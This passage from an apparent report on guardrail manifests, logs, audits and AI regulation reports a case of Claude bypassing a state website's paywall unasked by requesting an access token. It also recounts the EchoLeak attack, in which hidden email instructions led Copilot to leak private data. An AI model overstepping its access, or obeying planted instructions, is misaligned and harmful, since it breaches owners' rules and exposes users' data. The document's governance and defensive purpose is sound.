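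If one agent delegates work to another, the entry format in *Agent Flight Recorder* links their logs by including a digest of the parent event in the first agent's log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping such trails coherent. If a policy contains many rules, the log should also identify the rule behind each decision, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes.

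A company must also still have all three records when somebody complains. It can keep every version of a manifest indefinitely because the files are small and contain little personal data. Logs are harder to keep. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation begins.

### What tracing tools record about guardrails

Many companies already collect traces, which could supply much of the guardrail log. A trace covers one request and consists of spans, each recording a single step such as a tool call. The spans in a trace share an identifier that can serve as the run ID.

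OpenTelemetry, the main open standard for traces, has conventions for AI agents, but its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is still marked "Development". The changes that Greptime (2026) lists for versions 1.37 to 1.39 include an event for evaluation results and conventions for MCP, but nothing specific to guardrails. For now, companies mostly depend on what each vendor records.

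OpenAI's Agents SDK creates a span for each guardrail by default, and Databricks documents how MLflow, an open-source tracing tool, captures these checks. Microsoft has a more detailed format, with fields for the target of the check, the decision, the policy and the agent being guarded. A company using it should record the policy's version or digest in the policy field, as well as its name.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open-source library, creates a span for each guardrail that runs. NVIDIA's *Span Reference* lists the guardrail's name and type among the fields, but no configuration version or digest, so an investigator can't identify the right manifest from the trace alone. The company deploying the agent could configure the program at startup to add the manifest's digest to every span, but the digest would be wrong if somebody later changed a setting without restarting the program.

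Missing data in NVIDIA's traces doesn't necessarily mean that no guardrail ran. In its newer, experimental engine, the field `rail.stop` is "true" if a guardrail blocked the request and absent if the guardrail let it through. That engine's synchronous `check()` function creates no spans. The default engine builds its spans only after a request has finished, so a crash partway through might leave none.

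### Five findings

For each guardrail that might have prevented the harm, the review should reach one of five findings. The findings require different repairs, usually by different people.

| Finding | What the records show | Remedy | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guardrail was not attached | No entry in the manifest and none in the guardrail log | Attach it, or record an exception | The agent's owner and whoever approved the manifest |
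| It was attached, but not on the path taken | An entry in the manifest, but no decision for this run | Attach it to the run or the tool, or close the path | The team that designs the handoffs |
| It broke and failed open | An error, followed by the action | Change the error setting, or add a backup check | The team that operates the guardrail, or whoever chose "allow" |
| It ran and missed | A decision to allow the action | Add the case to the test set; retune, replace or supplement the guardrail | The guardrail's owner |
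| It flagged the action, but somebody overrode it or had set it only to log | A hit, followed by the action | Tighten the override rules, or turn on blocking | Whoever approved the override or the log-only setting |

If a decision is missing from the log, the guardrail may not have been on the path, or the log may have lost the entry. In one of Shaw's experiments, the database confirmed each entry before saving it to disk. Crashes in five runs erased the log entries for seven decisions that the system had already sent out, and the hash chain still passed verification every time. Before concluding that a guardrail was not on the path, an investigator should work out the effective guardrail set from the manifests and check whether it includes that guardrail.

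A broken guardrail can look like one that ran but missed the problem, as with the misspelled model name in OpenAI's guardrails library. Oathpost records such failures better. If it makes a decision without its usage counters, it marks the rules that depend on them as "not evaluated" instead of passed. If the decision service doesn't answer and the agent's role is allowed to fail open, the agent's software records that the call ran without a decision.

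Log-only guardrails can mislead in the opposite direction. In Oathpost's "observe" mode, a forbidden call has the decision `DENY` and the effective decision `ALLOW`, and the call goes ahead. An investigator who saw only the first field would conclude that the system had blocked the call.

A miss doesn't necessarily mean a guardrail has got worse, since the recall in the manifest's test evidence may already allow for some misses. Lowering the threshold after every miss would steadily increase false alarms.

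### An investor's name and commitment

Suppose the outage from the earlier example, in which an engineer let InvestorRelationsAgent answer without its confidentiality check, happened on Thursday, December 10, 2026. That afternoon, an investor's accountant asks PEConcierge who else has invested in Fund III. PEConcierge passes the question to InvestorRelationsAgent, which replies with another investor's name and the amount they committed. The named investor hears about it and complains on Monday.

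| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 10, 15:02 | The model behind the confidentiality check stops responding, and the agent's answers stop | Guardrail log |
| Dec 10, 15:14 | An engineer changes the check's error setting from "block" to "allow" | Configuration change log |
| Dec 10, 15:52 | The agent sends the accountant the answer | Web server log |
| Dec 10, 17:05 | The checking model recovers | Guardrail log |
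| Dec 11, 02:00 | The nightly comparison reports the wrong error setting | Comparison report |
| Dec 11, 09:10 | The engineer restores "block" | Configuration change log |
| Dec 11, 16:30 | Manifest version 9 replaces version 7 | Manifest archive |
| Dec 14, 10:20 | The investor complains | Email |

The investigator finds the answer in the web server's log, which gives its digest and the run ID, 88296. The guardrail log has six entries for that run. Five are passes: PEConcierge's four input checks and the check for personal data in the answer. This is the sixth:

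```yaml
time: 2026-12-10T15:52:46Z
run: 88296
answer_digest: sha256:4be1...
manifest_digest: sha256:2b90...
loaded_config_digest: sha256:d713...
guardrail: investor-confidentiality
check_model_served: none
score: none
outcome: check failed, answer released
```

The manifest digest leads to version 7, which lists the two checks on the final answer and refers to PEConcierge's manifest for the other four. These six are the effective guardrail set for a run that starts at PEConcierge and ends at InvestorRelationsAgent. Since all six have entries, none of the firm's listed guardrails was missing from the path.

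Next, the investigator considers each check that might have stopped the answer. The personal data check worked as designed, because version 7 uses version 0.2.0 of the firm's policy package, in which that check does not look for people's names. The confidentiality check was meant to catch such an answer, but it produced no score because its model was unavailable. Version 7 requires the software to block the answer in that case, and the investigator finds the reason the software released it in the change log.

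The confidentiality check broke after a change that nobody had approved, and it failed open. The engineer has already restored the setting, but somebody else could make the same change during the next outage. The firm could add a second checking model, make any emergency change to the setting expire after an hour, and require the manager on duty to approve it. The head of the platform team should be responsible for these repairs. The engineer made the change, but the firm's procedures offered no other way to restore the service.

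The investigator also searches the guardrail log for other answers with the same outcome and finds 38 between 15:14 and 17:05. Two of them name an investor. The firm could have run this search on Friday morning, when the nightly comparison showed the wrong setting, instead of waiting for a complaint.

### The same review without a manifest

Without the manifest, the investigator could still establish that the check had failed and that the software had released the answer. The change log would also show the switch from "block" to "allow", but not which setting the firm had approved. Failing open is the default in OpenAI's library, so the investigator might reasonably conclude that "allow" was the firm's normal setting and that the engineer had restored it. The investigator would then recommend reconsidering the policy, although the policy was right and somebody had bypassed it.

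The investigator would also have no list of the guardrails that should have run. If the program that started the run had left out both checks on the final answer, the guardrail log would contain only four passes, with no sign that anything was missing.

Finally, the investigator might judge the old incident by the current rules. Version 9 of the manifest uses a newer policy package that adds people's names to the check for personal data. Anyone who read only that package would conclude that the check had looked for names and missed them, and the security team could spend days looking for a nonexistent fault in the filter.

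Many companies would struggle to get even this far, judging by the low auditability scores Dutta and Moharir gave open-source agents. A manifest without logs would also be misleading, because version 7 would suggest that a broken check could not have released an answer.

### Two public cases

Public disputes about AI systems sometimes depend on which safeguards were active. McQue's NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong before the US midterm elections. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots. In October, 13.9% of their answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter,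 for example into missing a deadline; Claude was wrong about one time in three.

Anthropic's spokesperson, Michael Aciman, responded that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers had done part of the study through an API, the interface developers use. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's answers from the API against those from the website and found them comparable.

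Neither statement identifies the safeguards, but Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes several candidates. On the Claude.ai website, every conversation includes instructions on political neutrality, and questions about voting bring up a banner that directs users to TurboVote, a voter information service. Claude can also search the web for current information, but only if search is enabled. When Anthropic tested this with more than 600 prompts about the midterms, two of its models searched the web for 92% and 95% of them.

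These measures would have affected the results differently. Web search could correct an outdated registration deadline. The banner could help a voter who had received a wrong answer, but it wouldn't correct the answer. Instructions on neutrality would probably have little effect on dates. None of the three is strictly a guardrail, so a manifest that listed only guardrails would have left out the differences that mattered. The manifest would also need to include the digest of the instructions and the list of tools.

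The nonprofit's comparison suggests that the missing safeguards explain little of the error rate, but it was an internal check. A configuration record for each batch of answers, listing the interface, the model, the date and whether web search was on, would have been stronger evidence. The date matters because Anthropic had recently changed Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its responses to requests for voting advice. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) states that its safeguards pointed people to reliable sources, but the usage figures published with it are for Claude.ai, so they don't settle the argument about the API. The same argument arose in February 2024, when Meta called the findings of an earlier chatbot test "meaningless" because the test did not exactly mirror what users normally see (Fortune, 2024).

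EchoLeak was a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to users' email and files. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal private information, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues tried to analyse the case from public documents. They could tell that Copilot's defences had stopped neither the malicious email nor the disclosure, but not how those defences worked or what their limits were. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a filter missed the email or never inspected it. Ezell and colleagues conclude that investigators would need detailed activity logs and documentation of the defences before and after the fix.

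### What the manifest can't explain

A manifest can help explain why nothing stopped a harmful action, but not why the model attempted it. InvestorRelationsAgent named an investor even though its instructions told it to keep investors' information confidential. It may have misread the question, or a document it retrieved may have contained a hidden instruction. To find out, the investigator would need everything the model received during the run. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends documenting this context along with the agent's memory, external data and level of autonomy, both as designed and in practice.

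Some models also write out their reasoning before they act. The Singapore Consensus recommends logging it, while *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves it out because reasoning can contain private information and its form varies between models. For an agent like InvestorRelationsAgent, the firm could keep the reasoning in a restricted store for a few weeks. The investigator should treat it as a clue, since Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

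A manifest also gives little information about harms that no guardrail was meant to catch. In October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that Claude had bypassed a paywall on a Georgia state website while working on an internal statistics project. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026), nobody had asked Claude to do this. An old version of the site issued access tokens to visitors, and Claude requested one and used it to retrieve vote totals that the state normally charges for. Anthropic said it had since added "mitigations to block these kinds of actions".

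That statement leaves open whether an existing guardrail missed the request or no guardrail covered it. If none covered it, the finding would be "not attached", but attaching a guardrail from the company's existing list would not have helped. Someone would first have had to recognise that an agent might get around a paywall by itself, and then write a rule against it.

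## Audit, law and organisational assurance

An auditor judges whether a company's manifests are reliable as a whole, usually without an incident to start from, whereas an incident reviewer traces one harmful answer back to one manifest. The auditor tests whether every running agent has a manifest (completeness), whether the manifests match the live settings (accuracy), and whether the guardrails worked throughout the period under audit (operation).

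### Finding agents without a manifest

An auditor who samples only from the manifest archive will never find an agent that has no manifest. The search has to start from the agents, and no single list contains all of them. A cloud inventory lists the programs a company runs on rented computers, but not agents on employees' laptops. Identity records list the accounts and keys that programs use to log in, so ten agents that share a key look like one. The agent registry contains only the agents that somebody registered.

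Suppose the private equity firm audits its own agents and those of the companies it owns. The cloud inventories show 1,800 running agents and the identity records show 1,700. Of these, 1,530 appear in both, so there are 1,970 different agents in total. The registry has 1,900 entries.

| Running? | In the registry? | Manifest? | Agents | What the auditor asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,790 | A sample, to test accuracy |
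| Yes | Yes | No | 50 | A manifest, and an explanation of how the agent was released |
| Yes | No | No | 130 | An owner, or a shutdown |
| No | Yes | Not needed | 60 | Retirement of the entry and of any login the agent still has |

The deployment gate should have blocked the 50 registered agents that have no manifest, which suggests that it has a fault. The 130 unregistered agents probably never went through the gate.

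The overlap between the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many agents are in neither. The identity records contain 85% of the agents in the cloud inventories (1,530 of 1,800). If they also contain 85% of all the others, then 1,700 is 85% of the true total:

N ≈ (1,800 × 1,700) / 1,530 = 2,000

About 30 agents would then be missing from both lists. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by tagging some fish and seeing how many tagged ones turn up in the next catch. The estimate assumes that agents missing from one list are no more likely than others to be missing from the other list. A coding assistant that an employee runs on a laptop with a personal account is likely to be missing from both, so the real number is probably higher.

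#### Keeping a registry current

A registry entry can be much shorter than a manifest, but it should include the digest of the agent's current manifest. Registries go out of date because the people who could update them gain nothing from doing so. A firm could make registration the only way for an agent to get a login, and ask each agent's owner to confirm the entry every quarter. An agent whose owner had left would get a new owner or lose its login.

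This works best if each agent has its own identity instead of borrowing a developer's. The cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents, as the law firm Pillsbury reported. In October 2026, NIST added Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a series on the subject.

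### Sampling manifests for accuracy

The firm's nightly program already compares manifests with live settings, but the audited teams run that program, so an auditor can't rely on it without testing it. The auditor should take the live settings directly from each platform and compare them with a random sample of manifests.

If 59 agents show no mismatch, the auditor can report with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the manifests are wrong, by the same reasoning as for the jailbreak filter's perfect score (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). A single mismatch raises the bound to about 8%. An auditor who expects one mismatch needs a sample of 93 agents to support the 5% figure. The auditor has to fix the sample size beforehand, because adding agents until the result looks good can produce a good result even when too many manifests are wrong.

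Five per cent of 1,790 agents is about 90, and a simple random sample does not distinguish between them by risk. If 40 agents are in the highest risk tier, a sample of 59 has roughly a one in four chance of containing none of them. The auditor should therefore check all 40 and sample the rest.

The auditor also has to decide in advance what counts as a mismatch. An out-of-date `purpose` is untidy, but if `on_timeout` is set to "proceed" when the manifest has "reject", an agent can act without approval. If both counted equally, senior management would learn little from a report of "two mismatches".

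The auditor can also test the nightly program by changing settings on a few test agents, without warning the team, and seeing which changes the program reports. If it reports all of them, the auditor can rely much more on its results for the other agents and spend the time saved on fields that no program can verify, such as the stated reason for an exception.

### Testing a whole period

A manifest that is accurate on the day of an audit doesn't show which guardrails ran in earlier months. Accountants make the same distinction in their SOC 2 reports on cloud companies. A Type I report covers the design of a company's controls on one date, while a Type II report covers whether those controls worked over a period of months.

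Sampling is a poor way to find short failures. In the outage described earlier, InvestorRelationsAgent sent 38 answers without a working confidentiality check. If it sent 9,000 answers that December, a random sample of 59 would miss all 38 about 78% of the time. The auditor should search the entire log for outcomes such as "check failed, answer released", which takes a computer seconds. The auditor should also confirm that the guardrail log has the same number of released answers as the web server's log, because a shortfall in the guardrail log could mean that the check didn't run.

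A guardrail with no hits all year is harder to judge, because it may have had nothing to catch or it may have been broken. The auditor can check that the firm did its trial run with the dummy phone number every week.

Human approval needs its own test. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable in the past. A manager who has approved 200 correct capital call notices may not read the next one. The auditor can measure how long managers spend on each notice. With senior management's agreement, the auditor could also submit a notice with the wrong amount, after making sure that the email system won't send it.

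### Who writes, approves, tests and accepts

An agent's owner should write its manifest, because the owner's team knows what the agent does. That team usually wants to release the agent soon, so someone in security or risk management should approve the manifest. Internal audit then tests a sample of manifests and reports the results to the board, or at least to someone above both teams. Auditors shouldn't help design guardrails they will later audit.

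Senior management should decide whether to accept an exception, because an exception leaves the company exposed to a risk that its own rules forbid, and engineers and product managers have no authority to take that risk on its behalf. In InvestorRelationsAgent's manifest, the head of compliance accepted the exception for capital call notices, which is reasonable in a small firm. But the engineer who switched an error setting to "allow" during the outage in effect granted an exception too.

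Management also needs to see all the exceptions together. One team's request to skip the check for personal data may be sensible, but if thirty teams make the same request, the check is probably badly designed, and the firm would do better to fix it than to renew the exceptions each year.

A small company may not have enough people to separate these jobs. It can at least make sure nobody approves a manifest they wrote, and pay an outside auditor to test the manifests once a year.

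### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The `risk_tier` in a manifest is a company's own label and doesn't determine whether an agent is legally high-risk. InvestorRelationsAgent is in the firm's highest tier but probably isn't high-risk under the Act, whereas an agent that ranked job applicants for the firm's companies probably would be.

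Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or puts it into service under its own name, and fewer on the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds an agent for its own use is generally both provider and deployer.

#### Dates

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most of the duties that a manifest could help with, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

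| Duty | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Automatic logging (Article 12) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Deployers' duties (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring after release, and reports of serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Unclear: 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027 | Unclear: 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2028 |

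Sources differ on when the requirements for monitoring and incident reports start to apply. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert gives the same date for Annex I products. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates. The wording of the amendment supports August 2026, because it postpones only three sections of Chapter III, and these requirements are in Chapter IX (Articles 72 and 73).

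But one of the postponed sections contains the rules that make a system high-risk. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. It is hard to see whom the earlier date would bind in practice, so the later dates seem more likely to apply. A provider of a recruitment agent should still keep the records that an incident report would need, since they are easy to keep and nobody can recreate them later.

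The exemption gives providers a reason to keep old manifests. A provider that relies on it may have to show that a system's design hasn't changed significantly since the deadline, and an archive of dated manifests shows when each prompt, tool and guardrail changed. A lawyer would need to judge whether removing a guardrail is a "significant" change.

#### Documentation and logs

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page sets out what a provider's technical documentation must contain. Several items closely match manifest fields: the system's intended purpose, its version and how it relates to earlier versions, the versions of relevant software, the measures for human oversight, and the changes made over the system's life. Annex IV also requires test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. InvestorRelationsAgent's manifest links to its test results and includes a digest of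 them, but the firm would have to add the signatures.

Much of Annex IV is unrelated to guardrails, including the parts on training data, the reasons for design choices, accuracy for particular groups of people and the provider's whole risk management system. A manifest might fill a few pages of the technical documentation. Small and medium-sized companies may provide the information in a simplified way, but they must use a form that the Commission will design, so they couldn't submit a manifest instead.

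Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* explains that these records must help to identify when a system presents a risk or has been substantially modified. An ordinary log of questions and answers would do little to identify modifications. A log whose entries contain the manifest's digest would show when the configuration changed.

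#### Deployers

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to use a system according to the provider's instructions and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must keep the system logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk as defined by the Act, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it.

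InvestorRelationsAgent's manifest would be more helpful here if it also recorded how long the firm keeps the logs and named the person who can switch the agent off. It names the manager who approves notices, but only a training record would show that this manager is competent to judge them. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law, and they keep the logs with the records those rules require.

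A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. The provider must report it within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and sooner in the most serious cases, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*. Fifteen days is enough time to retrieve a manifest and compare it with the logs, but not to reconstruct six months of undocumented settings. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template for these incidents.

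The amended Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its tools or components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider will get. A provider could use that agreement to require a guardrail vendor to disclose which model runs each check and to give notice before changing it. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

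#### Where guardrails already decide whether a system is legal

A new rule has applied since 2 December 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk. It bans AI systems intended to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that could foreseeably and repeatedly create such material, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct reported misuse. The European Parliament and Council list "runtime prompt guardrails", refusal training and content filters among the possible measures, and expect the measures to demonstrably reduce the likelihood of such material being created.

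The provider of a photo-editing agent therefore has a strong reason to record which guardrails protect the agent, how they performed in tests and when the provider tightened them after a complaint. The ban doesn't prescribe a format for that record either.

A manifest that lists a guardrail the system never ran could also expose a company to a fine. When the same company makes both the model and the product, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, inspect premises and order the company to preserve its data. It can fine a company that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

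### Voluntary standards and frameworks

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires procedures for tasks such as planning operations and evaluating performance. An organisation can be certified to the standard, but the certificate covers its management system and doesn't establish that any one agent is well protected. An auditor would probably accept manifests as evidence that an organisation follows its procedure for releasing agents.

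NIST's AI Risk Management Framework groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The manifest's owner and approvals roughly fit under "govern", its purpose and tools under "map", its test evidence under "measure", and its guardrails and exceptions under "manage".

Mavračić points out that the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework set out what information an organisation needs but not a machine-readable format for it. The argument favours Mavračić's own proposal, Policy Cards, which are meant to fill that gap and have fields mapped to all three. But Annex IV of the AI Act supports the point, because a provider could satisfy the annex with a long text document that no program could compare with a running system.

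#### NIST's work on agents in 2026

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). The initiative covers security, identity and agents' ability to work together. NIST also arranged sessions to hear from the finance, health care and education sectors.

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies use the term "super intelligence" (SI), but they define an SI agent as a generative model with software that gives it tools to act, which would include InvestorRelationsAgent. The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies add that companies deploying such agents may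 use them too.

Practices include validating and securing the monitors that watch an agent, collecting and retaining evidence, and verifying containment before an agent resumes work. The first resembles the trial runs in the firm's deployment gate. The agencies also define a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A manifest would help to establish what the explicit controls were, but it can't list the implicit policies that the definition also covers. The definition excludes actions that an attacker directed, so a data leak caused by a prompt injection would not count.

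More guidance is likely. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, announced a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants. It lists two areas for future work, which are evidence collection and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users. This work could eventually lead to an official list of the records a deployer should keep, but NIST hasn't published one.

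#### Singapore

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, launched in January 2026, comes closest to covering what a manifest would record. It advises organisations to limit each agent's autonomy and access to tools and data, define the points at which a person must approve an action, apply technical controls such as testing and lists of permitted services, and inform and train users. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information describes it as guidance and a "living document" open to feedback.

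According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, organisations should put guardrails on tools, test whether agents follow policy and use tools accurately, release agents in stages and monitor them in real time. They should also allocate responsibilities among developers, deployers, operators and end users. InvestorRelationsAgent's manifest could supply much of the evidence for these measures, but not for user training or staged release.

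### A duty to document is not a duty to keep a manifest

None of these laws, standards and frameworks requires a company to keep a deployment manifest, so a vendor that sells a manifest tool as "required by the AI Act" is overstating the law. The AI Act requires documentation and logs for some systems, and the others recommend or require good processes. A company can comply with all of them and still be unable to list the guardrails that protected a particular agent on a given date.

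A manifest can still make compliance cheaper, because one file supplies evidence for several purposes.

| Source of the request | What a manifest can supply | What the company needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, technical documentation | Purpose, versions, oversight measures, links to tests, history of changes | Training data, design choices, risk management system, signed test reports |
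| AI Act, logging | Location of the logs, and a digest to include in each entry | The logs themselves |
| AI Act, deployers' duties | Owner, approvers, time limits | Training records, six months of logs, notices to authorities |
| AI Act, serious incidents | The configuration in force at the time | An account of what happened and why |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Examples showing that staff followed a procedure | The procedures, management reviews |
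| NIST's framework | Ownership, purpose, test evidence, exceptions | An assessment of the harm an agent could do |
| Singapore's framework | Limits on tools, approval points, guardrails | User training, staged release, live monitoring |

### How far companies have got

Nobody appears to have surveyed how many companies keep guardrail manifests, so the evidence on adoption is indirect. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey found that few organisations keep a real-time registry. A company without a current list can compile one from cloud and identity records, as the auditor did above, but most companies would have to do this before they could test whether their manifests were complete. The range of available tools is weak evidence of use. Microsoft, AWS and others publish ways to define guardrails in files, but a company can install such a tool without recording who approved anything.

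Public disclosure is also poor, as the gaps in Staufer and colleagues' index showed. Developers may keep better records than they publish, but customers can't tell whether they do.

Outside evaluators do test the leading developers' models. The nonprofit METR has evaluated models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and so has Apollo Research.

Tests of a developer's models don't cover how the private equity firm set up its own agents, so the firm would need its own auditor. The audit contract should let the auditor report a bad result without the firm's permission, since an auditor who needed permission would be of little use to investors.

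### Will manifests become paperwork?

Sceptics can point to many cases where auditors counted documents and teams responded by producing more of them. A team with a deadline will copy another agent's manifest and change the name, and a reviewer with forty files to approve won't read them closely. European legislators acknowledged a related problem when they amended the AI Act, citing a compliance burden "heavier than expected". They also replaced a planned compulsory template for monitoring plans with guidance that includes a voluntary one.

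OpenAI takes the opposite view, arguing that security reviews become "approvals instead of interrogations" if a policy travels with the code. That may be right, but an approval can be fast because the reviewer had good evidence or because nobody read the file. An auditor can find out which by adding a few faulty manifests to the queue. If reviewers approve one whose timeout outcome is "proceed" for a payment tool, the approval step is only a formality.

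The objection applies most to manifests that people write by hand and least to files that the running system loads, because a team that neglects such a file breaks its own agent. For low-risk agents, a generated manifest takes almost no effort to produce, so it does little harm even if nobody reads it. A company should also be willing to remove unused fields, for example by dropping `stakeholders` from the next version of the format if no reviewer, engineer or auditor has used it in a year.

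An audit target of "100% of agents have a manifest" rewards teams for copying manifests. The firm could instead report how many manifests failed to match the live settings, how long each mismatch lasted, and how many releases the gate stopped for a good reason. If the manifests changed no decisions in a year, that would strongly suggest they had become a formality.

### Does publishing a manifest help attackers?

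A manifest that records a filter's full settings can help an attacker, who can use them to rehearse against a private copy, as described earlier. Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key, and some people apply the same principle to guardrails. It fits guardrails such as a read-only database login or a list of permitted email recipients, because knowing the rule doesn't help anyone break it. It doesn't fit a filter that relies on a model's judgement, because such a filter always misses something and details of its settings make the misses easier to find.

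Hiding the mere existence of a jailbreak filter gains very little, because anyone who can use an agent can send it hundreds of messages and learn roughly what it blocks. Secrecy also prevents customers from comparing products and researchers from knowing which safeguards were active when they tested one, as in the dispute over chatbots' answers on voting.

The company doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It can produce three versions of each manifest from one source file.

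| Content | Staff who run the agent | Auditors and regulators | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and purpose | Full | Full | Purpose, and a contact for problems |
| Guardrails and where they run | Full | Full | Types of check, and what they cover |
| Thresholds and checking models | Full | Full | Omitted |
| Instructions for checking models | Digest; full text for the security team | Full text, on the company's premises | Omitted |
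| Test results | Full | Full, with the test sets | Date and a short summary |
| Human approval | Full | Full, with approval times | Which actions need a person |
| Exceptions | Those for their own agents | All | Omitted while the gap is open |

Staff outside the team don't need the detailed version of the manifest. An employee can attack an agent too, and knows more than an outsider about what the agent can reach.

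For InvestorRelationsAgent, the public version might look like this:

```yaml
agent: investor relations assistant
purpose: answers questions about funds and sends capital call notices
checks_on_questions: jailbreaks, harmful content, personal data, topic
checks_on_answers: personal data, confidential investor information
a_person_approves: every capital call notice
last_tested: 2026-12-11
report_a_problem: investor relations team
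full_manifest_digest: sha256:c8f2...
```

The summary would also help the firm follow Singapore's advice to tell users what an agent can do and whom to contact if it malfunctions. Its last line is a digest of the full manifest, which commits the firm to one version without revealing the contents. An auditor who has the full file can compute its digest, confirm that it matches, and check that the summary is fair. Investors can't check the summary's fairness themselves, so the firm should publish the auditor's statement next to it, with the auditor's name, the date and the version examined.

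Leaving out open exceptions is the hardest choice to defend. `send_notice` has no automatic check for personal data until the end of January, and investors might reasonably want to know that. But if the firm disclosed the gap publicly, fraudsters could exploit it. The firm can tell its auditor about the exception at once and tell investors after closing it, provided that a limit, such as one renewal, stops it from repeatedly extending the exception to avoid disclosure.
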